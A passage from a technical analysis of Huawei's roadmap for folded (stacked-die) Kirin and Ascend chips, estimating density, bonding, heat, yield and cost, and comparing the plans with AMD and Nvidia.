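| 2031 | about 5 GHz | over 400 million | 295 million | Planned |

This correction does not invalidate the 2031 target. TechSoda, citing SemiAnalysis, says 295 million is on a par with TSMC's 1.4-nanometre-class process. Huawei's counting formula is a minor problem because it inflates every chip's figure by a similar amount.

Ahmad and Wagner's more serious objection is that Huawei compares its own stack with single layers from other companies. They calculated density Huawei's way for AMD's MI450X, a 2026 AI accelerator that stacks a 2-nanometre-class die on a 3-nanometre-class one. The result was 460 million transistors per square millimetre, 56 percent more than Huawei's target for 2031.

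The comparison somewhat favors AMD. The 460 million appears to be the sum of the two processes' full logic densities, whereas Huawei's 238 million includes only a little over half of what the Kirin's second layer could hold. But even two full N+3 layers would reach only about 227 million by the Bohr metric, half of AMD's figure.

Even with equal density, Huawei's chip would not be equal to a flat 1.4-nanometre one. Zhang Binlei of ZICC told Caixin that architecture cannot erase the performance gaps between manufacturing generations. One reason is that smaller transistors generally need less energy to switch. Stacking older transistors can fit as many into the same footprint, but each one uses more energy, and Epoch AI expects the result to trail a flat 1.4-nanometre chip in power efficiency. "Equivalent" is therefore best read as describing how many transistors fit, rather than speed or battery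 life.

### Which steps have chips behind them

Only the first two folded chips have been made. Huawei sells one, and by July it was testing the other, Kirin 2027. TechSoda reported that month that the basic architecture of the 2028 and 2029 chips was complete and that the designs were going through final checks before a factory made the first samples. Ahmad and Wagner treat the clock speeds for those later chips as targets, and note that the power consumption of the 3.39-gigahertz core is unknown.

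The plan is gradual until 2029, with clock speed rising by 8 or 9 percent a year and density by about 5 percent. Density then jumps by 37 percent between 2030 and 2031, which is the largest step on the roadmap and the one with the least evidence behind it. Huawei described that step as a "revolutionary doubling upgrade", according to Gizmochina's *Huawei previews Kirin 2026 chip with higher transistor density and efficiency* (2026), though 37 percent is well short of doubling.

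The target date is also less firm than the announcement suggested. He's May paper says in its closing section that density will pass 400 million by 2031, but an earlier passage gives 2026 to 2035 as the period for reaching "400 MTr/mm² and beyond". TrendForce reports that the July version also gives the longer period. A chip that reached 400 million in 2034 would fall within that period but miss the public target by three years.

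### Folding more of the chip

The rise from 238 to 292 million doesn't require smaller transistors. According to Epoch AI, Huawei will spend these years spreading more of the chip across two layers. This makes heat harder to manage, since designers have fewer cool places left for busy circuits. It also makes it harder to keep yield high, because more signals have to cross between layers that may run at different speeds.

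It may raise costs as well. If the Kirin 9050 Pro's lower die uses the older N+2 process, as the die photographs suggest, the present combination cannot reach 292 million. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements imply a gate pitch of 63 nanometres and a cell height of 252 for N+2, so by Huawei's formula a full N+2 layer holds about 126 million transistors per square millimetre. Adding a full N+3 layer gives

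154 + 126 = 280 million.

Huawei would have to move the lower die to N+3 or a denser process before 2030. In the earlier cost model, using N+3 for both dies raised the cost of a working stack from about $88 to $153, so Huawei needs SMIC's yields to improve before then.

### Finer bonds

Zhou says Huawei plans to reduce its bond pitch from 1.5 micrometres to 1 in Kirin 2027, and to 0.48 within five years. At 0.48 micrometres, a square millimetre has room for about 4.3 million connections, almost ten times as many as today. This would let signals cross between layers with much shorter detours. Zhou also says it would let designers connect directly to the finest metal layers, which is an overstatement, because N+3's finest wires are only 32.5 nanometres apart and about 15 of them would fit within the spacing of one bond.

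The main cost of a finer pitch is yield. To keep at least a third of each pad touching its partner, as in Kirin 2026, Huawei would have to align pads 0.24 micrometres wide to within

0.24 × ⅔ = 0.16 micrometres.

That is three times as accurate as the present limit of 0.5. A temperature difference of one degree between the wafers would shift their edges by more than the full width of such a pad. Imec's laboratory result of 0.25 micrometres shows that the pitch is physically possible, but not that a factory can achieve it on millions of chips. Bonding costs would also rise if Huawei had to replace its older tools, though bonding is a small part of the total. Finer bonds add little heat, and the shorter detours should save some power.

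### A third layer or smaller transistors

Folding more of the chip across two layers cannot explain the jump to 400 million, because two full N+3 layers hold at most about 310 million by Huawei's count. Ahmad and Wagner suggest a third active layer, some use of EUV, or much denser flat transistors. EUV is the least likely by 2031, since Epoch AI does not expect China's own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. The next table shows which combinations could reach 295 million on the Bohr metric, using Ahmad and Wagner's densities for N+3 and their estimates for two possible successors.

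| Stack | Most it could hold per mm² | Share Huawei would have to fill |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of N+3 | 227 million | Cannot reach it |
| Two layers of N+4 | 276 million | Cannot reach it |
| Two layers of N+5 | 327 million | 90% |
| Three layers of N+3 | 340 million | 87% |
| Three layers of N+4 | 413 million | 71% |

For comparison, Kirin 2026 fills about 77 percent of what two N+3 layers could hold. Epoch AI describes the 2031 chip in one place as two 5-nanometre-class dies, but says elsewhere that the target requires three or more layers. N+4 would be the 5-nanometre-class process, and by these estimates two N+4 layers would fall about 7 percent short of the target. Huawei therefore needs either a third layer or N+5, the process two generations beyond N+3. SMIC has shipped neither N+4 nor N+5.

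Adding a third layer is a bigger change than adding the second was. When two dies already face each other, a third has to attach to the back of one of them, so its signals must pass through that die's silicon in TSVs. According to He's May paper, Huawei can place TSVs just under 6 micrometres apart, about four times the spacing of the bonds, so each TSV takes up the space of up to 16 bonds. Huawei plans to connect its TSVs to a lower level of wiring, which He says would free more than 30 percent of the routing space in the upper levels. Huawei also needs a bonding process that works at lower temperatures, because each bonding step reheats the finished layers.

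Heat and yield both get much worse. In the earlier example, a buried layer producing 1 watt per square millimetre was 5 °C hotter than the layer above it. With three such layers, the heat of two has to cross the upper boundary and the heat of one has to cross the lower boundary, so the deepest layer is

2 × 5 + 1 × 5 = 15 °C

hotter than the top one. The top layer itself is also hotter, because the cooler has to remove 3 watts per square millimetre instead of 2.

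At 0.5 fatal flaws per square centimetre, adding a third die and a second bond cuts the share of working stacks from 28 to 15 percent and raises the cost of each working stack from $153 to about $450. If SMIC halved its flaw density, a working three-layer stack would cost about $180, compared with $84 for two layers. A third layer is therefore affordable only if SMIC first makes individual dies with far fewer flaws.

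The alternative, N+5, avoids the third layer but brings the cost and yield problems of shrinking. Ahmad and Wagner's version moves power wiring to the back of the wafer, which SMIC has not yet done in production.

### Reaching 5 gigahertz

A clock speed of 5 gigahertz is 61 percent higher than 3.1 gigahertz. If voltage and capacitance stayed the same, the core would draw 61 percent more power in a footprint that folding has already reduced. To keep power constant, Huawei would have to cut the product of capacitance and voltage squared by 38 percent. If it lowered only the voltage, the core would have to run much faster at about 0.87 volts than it does now at 1.1.

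Shorter wires help with both, but the first chip's gain of 0.35 gigahertz came from moving caches under the cores. He expects deeper CPU folding to take years. Her paper also projects that Kirin efficiency will more than double in three to five years "under typical use", rather than at top speed.

Heat is thus the main obstacle to 5 gigahertz. Yield would also fall because some chips that work at 4 gigahertz would fail at 5, though Huawei could sell those as slower models. The near-term clock speeds are much more credible because Huawei already has test chips for 3.39 gigahertz, and reaching 4 gigahertz by 2029 would take two more increases of about the same size.

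### When Huawei plans to fold its AI chips

He's May paper says the Ascend 990 will be the first folded AI accelerator, around 2030, while the digest of Caixin's June article gives 2030 or 2031. Until then, the Ascend line will use side-by-side dies and more conventional stacking.

Huawei has since brought some Ascend chips forward. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that it split the Ascend 960 into two versions, moved the training version up by three quarters and named a chip for 2029. Huawei also admitted that supply could not keep up. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, also reports a shift of several quarters. But Epoch AI lists the 960 as not using folding, so its earlier arrival is weak evidence of when folding will be ready.

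A server processor might provide an earlier test. According to the Caixin digest, Huawei has already applied LogicFolding to the Kunpeng 950, raising its projected density by 33 percent to 130 million transistors per square millimetre. Server chips run under heavy load for hours, so temperatures and yields from a folded Kunpeng would be more informative about Ascend than any phone test. But the claim needs confirmation, because the digest is AI-generated and He's May paper presents only the Kirin as a folded chip.

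### Cooling a chip that never rests

Epoch AI puts a phone chip's power at perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend's at hundreds. The phone chip also reaches its maximum only in bursts, while a data centre operator wants an expensive accelerator to work at full speed all day. Under constant load, every part of the cooling system has to remove heat as fast as the chip produces it.

If the two 400-square-millimetre dies of an Ascend 950 together draw 500 watts (an assumed figure), their power density is about 0.63 watts per square millimetre, compared with 0.08 for a 10-watt phone chip the size of the Kirin. A second layer drawing the same power would double the accelerator's power density to 1.25, above the limit of about 1 watt per square millimetre for conventional passive cooling.

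Liquid cooling makes a large difference here because water carries heat away far better than air. Many AI servers already pump water through a metal plate on top of the chip. The example below assumes that the chip's average temperature rises by 60 °C for each watt per square millimetre with air cooling, and by 30 °C with liquid cooling.

| Cooling | Flat chip, 500 W | Two layers, 1,000 W |
|---|---|---|
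| Air at 30 °C | 68 °C | 105 °C |
| Liquid at 40 °C | 59 °C | 78 °C |

With air cooling, the two-layer chip's average temperature would be about where many processors slow down, and its hot spots would be well above that. Liquid cooling would leave some margin. If folding also cut power by 30 percent, as Geekerwan measured for the phone's CPU, the average would fall to 83 °C with air and 66 °C with liquid.

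But a cold plate cools only the outside of the stack. It doesn't reduce the thermal resistance between the layers, which would make the buried layer about 3 °C hotter in this example, or help the thinned silicon spread heat away from a hot spot. Pumping liquid between the layers would avoid some of these problems, but the channels would take space from the bonds that folding depends on. Huawei is working on better thermal contact materials and advanced cooling, according to Silicon Semiconductor.

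An accelerator also needs much more current than a phone chip. At the same voltage, a 1,000-watt accelerator needs 100 times as much current as a 10-watt phone chip, and that current has to pass through less than seven times the area. Designers could add TSVs, which take space from transistors, or make each one carry more current. Huawei plans to deliver power through the back of the chip and to put voltage regulators inside the package. The regulators would let power enter the package at a higher voltage, which requires less current.

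AI work divides easily among many slow units, so in one respect AI chips suit folding better than phone processors do. By the earlier estimates, the phone's new NPU does about 1.8 times as much work per unit of energy as the old one, even at full speed. An operator with a fixed electricity supply would value that gain highly, even if each chip ran hotter.

### Keeping a folded accelerator supplied with data

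More logic is useful only if data reaches it quickly enough. In today's AI chips, memory sits beside the logic die and connects through its edges. If a die doubles in width, its area and computing capacity quadruple, but its edges only double in length. He calls this the fan-out dilemma. Epoch AI points out that folding logic alone makes the imbalance worse, because it adds computing capacity without lengthening the edges.

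Huawei's answer is to stack memory on the logic as well, so that data can pass through the whole face of the die. The phone chip offers some support for this, since it already has cache directly under its processors. But the main memory of an AI chip is DRAM, which loses its stored data faster as it warms up. Placing it on a hot accelerator would give Huawei a second temperature limit to meet, and memory between the logic and the cooler would be in the path of the heat.

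### Why yield falls with size

Large dies already have low yields, and stacking makes yield fall much faster with size. If the Kirin 9020 has the 70 percent yield that Epoch AI assumes, an 800-square-millimetre die from the same process would have a yield of 12 percent. The table applies the same defect density to other die sizes and excludes bonding losses.

| Area of each die | One good die | Two good dies in a stack |
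|---|---|---|
| 121 mm², Kirin 9050 Pro | 73% | 53% |
| 200 mm² | 59% | 35% |
| 400 mm², Ascend 950 | 35% | 12% |
| 800 mm² | 12% | under 2% |

These figures leave out the fact that AI chips have many identical cores and can be sold with some switched off. Suppose a stack of two 400-square-millimetre dies has 32 cores and Huawei can sell it with up to four switched off. If a quarter of the area holds shared circuits that must work, and each flaw elsewhere disables one core, about 58 percent of stacks would be usable instead of 12 percent. The calculation counts the flaws in both dies, so it already covers cores that span both layers and fail if either half is bad. Epoch AI's very low yields for large stacks are therefore too pessimistic for chips that can tolerate bad cores.

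Huawei can also avoid very large stacks. It could bond wafers of 200-square-millimetre dies, cut them into stacks, test the stacks and place only the good ones side by side in a package. Signals between neighbouring stacks would then travel further, losing part of the benefit of folding, and each package would need more assembly.

The years of phone production before 2030 should help with all this. Epoch AI notes that China's packaging companies have decades of experience, and that the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its products. Phone production could also provide experience with bonding tens of millions of stacks, but only if Huawei extends folding beyond its most expensive models. That experience would reduce bonding errors and flaws in general, but it would help less with keeping large wafers flat under much bigger dies or removing a kilowatt of heat from a stack.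 Futurum considers Huawei's ability to extend the approach across its whole product line unproven.

### What a folded Ascend would compete with

Epoch AI expects China's memory supply to improve by 2028, which would make the weaker performance of each Ascend chip a growing part of Huawei's disadvantage. Folding addresses that problem directly, but Nvidia plans to stack logic sooner. Its Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly use stacked dies made on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre-class process. Epoch AI estimates that if both layers use that process, Feynman would fit more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with 137 million for a flat Ascend on N+4.

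Two full layers of N+4 would raise Huawei's figure to about 276 million. A folded Ascend in 2030 could therefore cut Nvidia's density advantage from nearly four times to a little under two, if Nvidia made no progress after Feynman. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia could already be shipping Feynman's successor by then.
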